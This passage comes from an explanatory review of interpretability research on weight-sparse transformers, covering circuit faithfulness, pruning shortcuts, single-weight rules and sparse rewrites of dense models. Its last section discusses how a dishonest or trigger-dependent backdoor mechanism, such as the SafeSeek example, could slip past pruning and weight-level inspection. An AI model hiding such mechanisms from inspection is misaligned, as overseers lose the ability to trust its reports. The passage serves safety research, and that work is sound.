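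Two of the six were programs that researchers had compiled into a transformer's weights, and these passed all three tests. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models did worse. One, which continues repeated sequences, passed the second and third tests, and one for documenting code passed only the third. The other two failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from a subnetwork for comparing years, and about 20% from one for working out who receives something in a sentence, without making either a worse match for the model. All of the discovered subnetworks were still far better than random ones.

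Gao and colleagues search for small subnetworks directly, which should leave fewer unnecessary connections. But a search for the smallest part that does a task can find a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced Gao and colleagues' main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller subnetworks than a dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

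Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which a sentence had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have assembled it from parts that did other things. Some nodes also changed roles. For example, one that was active for men's names in the full model was active for women's names after pruning.

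The most relevant test for architecture selection used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the examples used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's worked equally well. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first person's gender. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting subnetworks used the opposite of the second person's gender and got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

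So selecting by loss and size often produced a subnetwork that used a shortcut, even though the original model had the intended mechanism. The task is tiny, and Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their average, which gave smaller subnetworks but may have made the problem worse. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and asks whether sparse models would still have smaller subnetworks under a stricter method. A commenter on the post proposes letting an adversary switch discarded nodes back on in whatever combination does the most harm. A subnetwork that works only because the discarded parts happen to cancel out would then fail.

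A behaviour may also have no single correct subnetwork. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can contain several subnetworks that share few connections and all reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible combinations of parts that some different ones add up to almost the same output. Results also depend on how units are disabled. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting units to zero and replacing their activity with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five ordinary language models, subnetworks made of whole components were similar across examples of a task but also overlapped heavily between tasks. Subnetworks made of individual units were specific to a task but varied between examples.

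*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers methods with proofs, including proofs of several kinds of minimality, that hold over a continuous range of inputs instead of a sample. It demonstrates the methods on standard vision networks. For language models, the size of a subnetwork is still best read as an upper limit on what the task needs, given one way of disabling the rest of the network.

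### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes short rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

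A rule passes if keeping the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage from removing it everywhere, and keeping it only where the rule does *not* apply undoes at most 25%. A rule that covers more than half of the text doesn't count, since "always" would otherwise pass too easily. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on new text, first on a single sample and then reliably across ten.

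| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, because both learned from the same stories. Sparse training raised the share of readable weights about sixfold, but more than 90% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these may have a meaning that the rules can't express, since most rules use only one or two neighbouring words. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

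### From sparse models back to dense ones

Sparse models need too much compute to replace the ones people use, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer that translates the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's and back. Part of the training loss measures translation errors. Another part uses hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

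If the bridge between the two models works, changing a readable node in the sparse model should have a predictable effect in the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave a dense model code with a double quotation mark and shifted the sparse model's node for the type of mark towards "single". When they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar intervention on whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

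Yan and colleagues skip the second model and rewrite the dense model's own weights. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ AB.

Each column of A, with the matching row of B, acts as a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then trained the nonzero values further. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Producing it also took less than 1% as much text. On two of four tasks, the subnetworks in the two models were about equally small. On the other two, removing the subnetwork from the model trained to be sparse did almost no harm or even helped, so that subnetwork failed the test of necessity. But that model was only about 68% sparse,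 far less than Gao and colleagues' sparsest.

The rewritten model is still an approximation, so it could lack a hidden trigger that the original contains.

Other methods make attention or activations sparse instead of weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) cut the attention connections of models with up to seven billion weights to about 0.4%, without raising their loss, and found subnetworks with up to 100 times fewer connections between components. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) let only 8 of 8,192 units per layer be active at once. A language model could predict when a unit would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for units in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model was more readable but had eight times as many units in these layers, so a penalty on size would have favoured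 the dense one.

### Readable is not the same as honest

None of these experiments tested deception. Their tasks involve things like quotation marks, pronouns and comparing years, where the model has no belief to misreport. Gao and colleagues mention deception only as something bridges might later be used to study, using a sparse model to explain a dense one on a narrow but important set of inputs.

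There is little reason to expect a dishonest mechanism to be larger than an honest one. Suppose a network in the warehouse used something like the quotation-mark subnetwork for its reports. One unit would represent whether the door is open, and an attention head would copy that value to the answer. Reversing the sign of a single weight would make the network report the opposite of what it represents. The two versions would have the same number of connections, description length and amount of computation, so no penalty on size would favour either one, although anyone reading the weights could tell them apart.

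A network that always lied would fail in training if the labels were correct. Lying only in some situations takes extra connections, but perhaps not many. *SafeSeek* isolated a subnetwork for a hidden trigger. Run on its own, the subnetwork misbehaved every time the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. It was also small and cleanly separate from the rest of the model, and sparse training is meant to encourage both qualities.

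The usual tests could also miss a dishonest mechanism that depends on a trigger. Pruning for a task disables whatever the task's examples don't need, including any connections that matter only when a trigger is present. What remains could be sufficient and necessary for the task, and easy to read, without including the dishonest mechanism. The single-weight test could miss it too, because a weight that matters only when a trigger is present has no effect on text without one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train or prune networks to increase the share of readable weights. This would make more of a network open to inspection, but a dishonest mechanism could remain in the part that the rules don't describe.

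Sparse models at least make it possible to list what an explanation leaves out. The explanation of the quotation-mark subnetwork does not account for 32 of its 41 connections, but someone checking for hidden behaviour could follow each of them. The components in the bracket example have well over a thousand connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the mechanism without already knowing the task.

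Honesty would probably involve far more than two units and two attention channels. In a comment on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which announced the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo presumed the same of the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, and asked how the method could scale to them. Gao and colleagues expect that explanations of complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even if all goes well, and that people might need AI systems to make sense of them. They also say that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.
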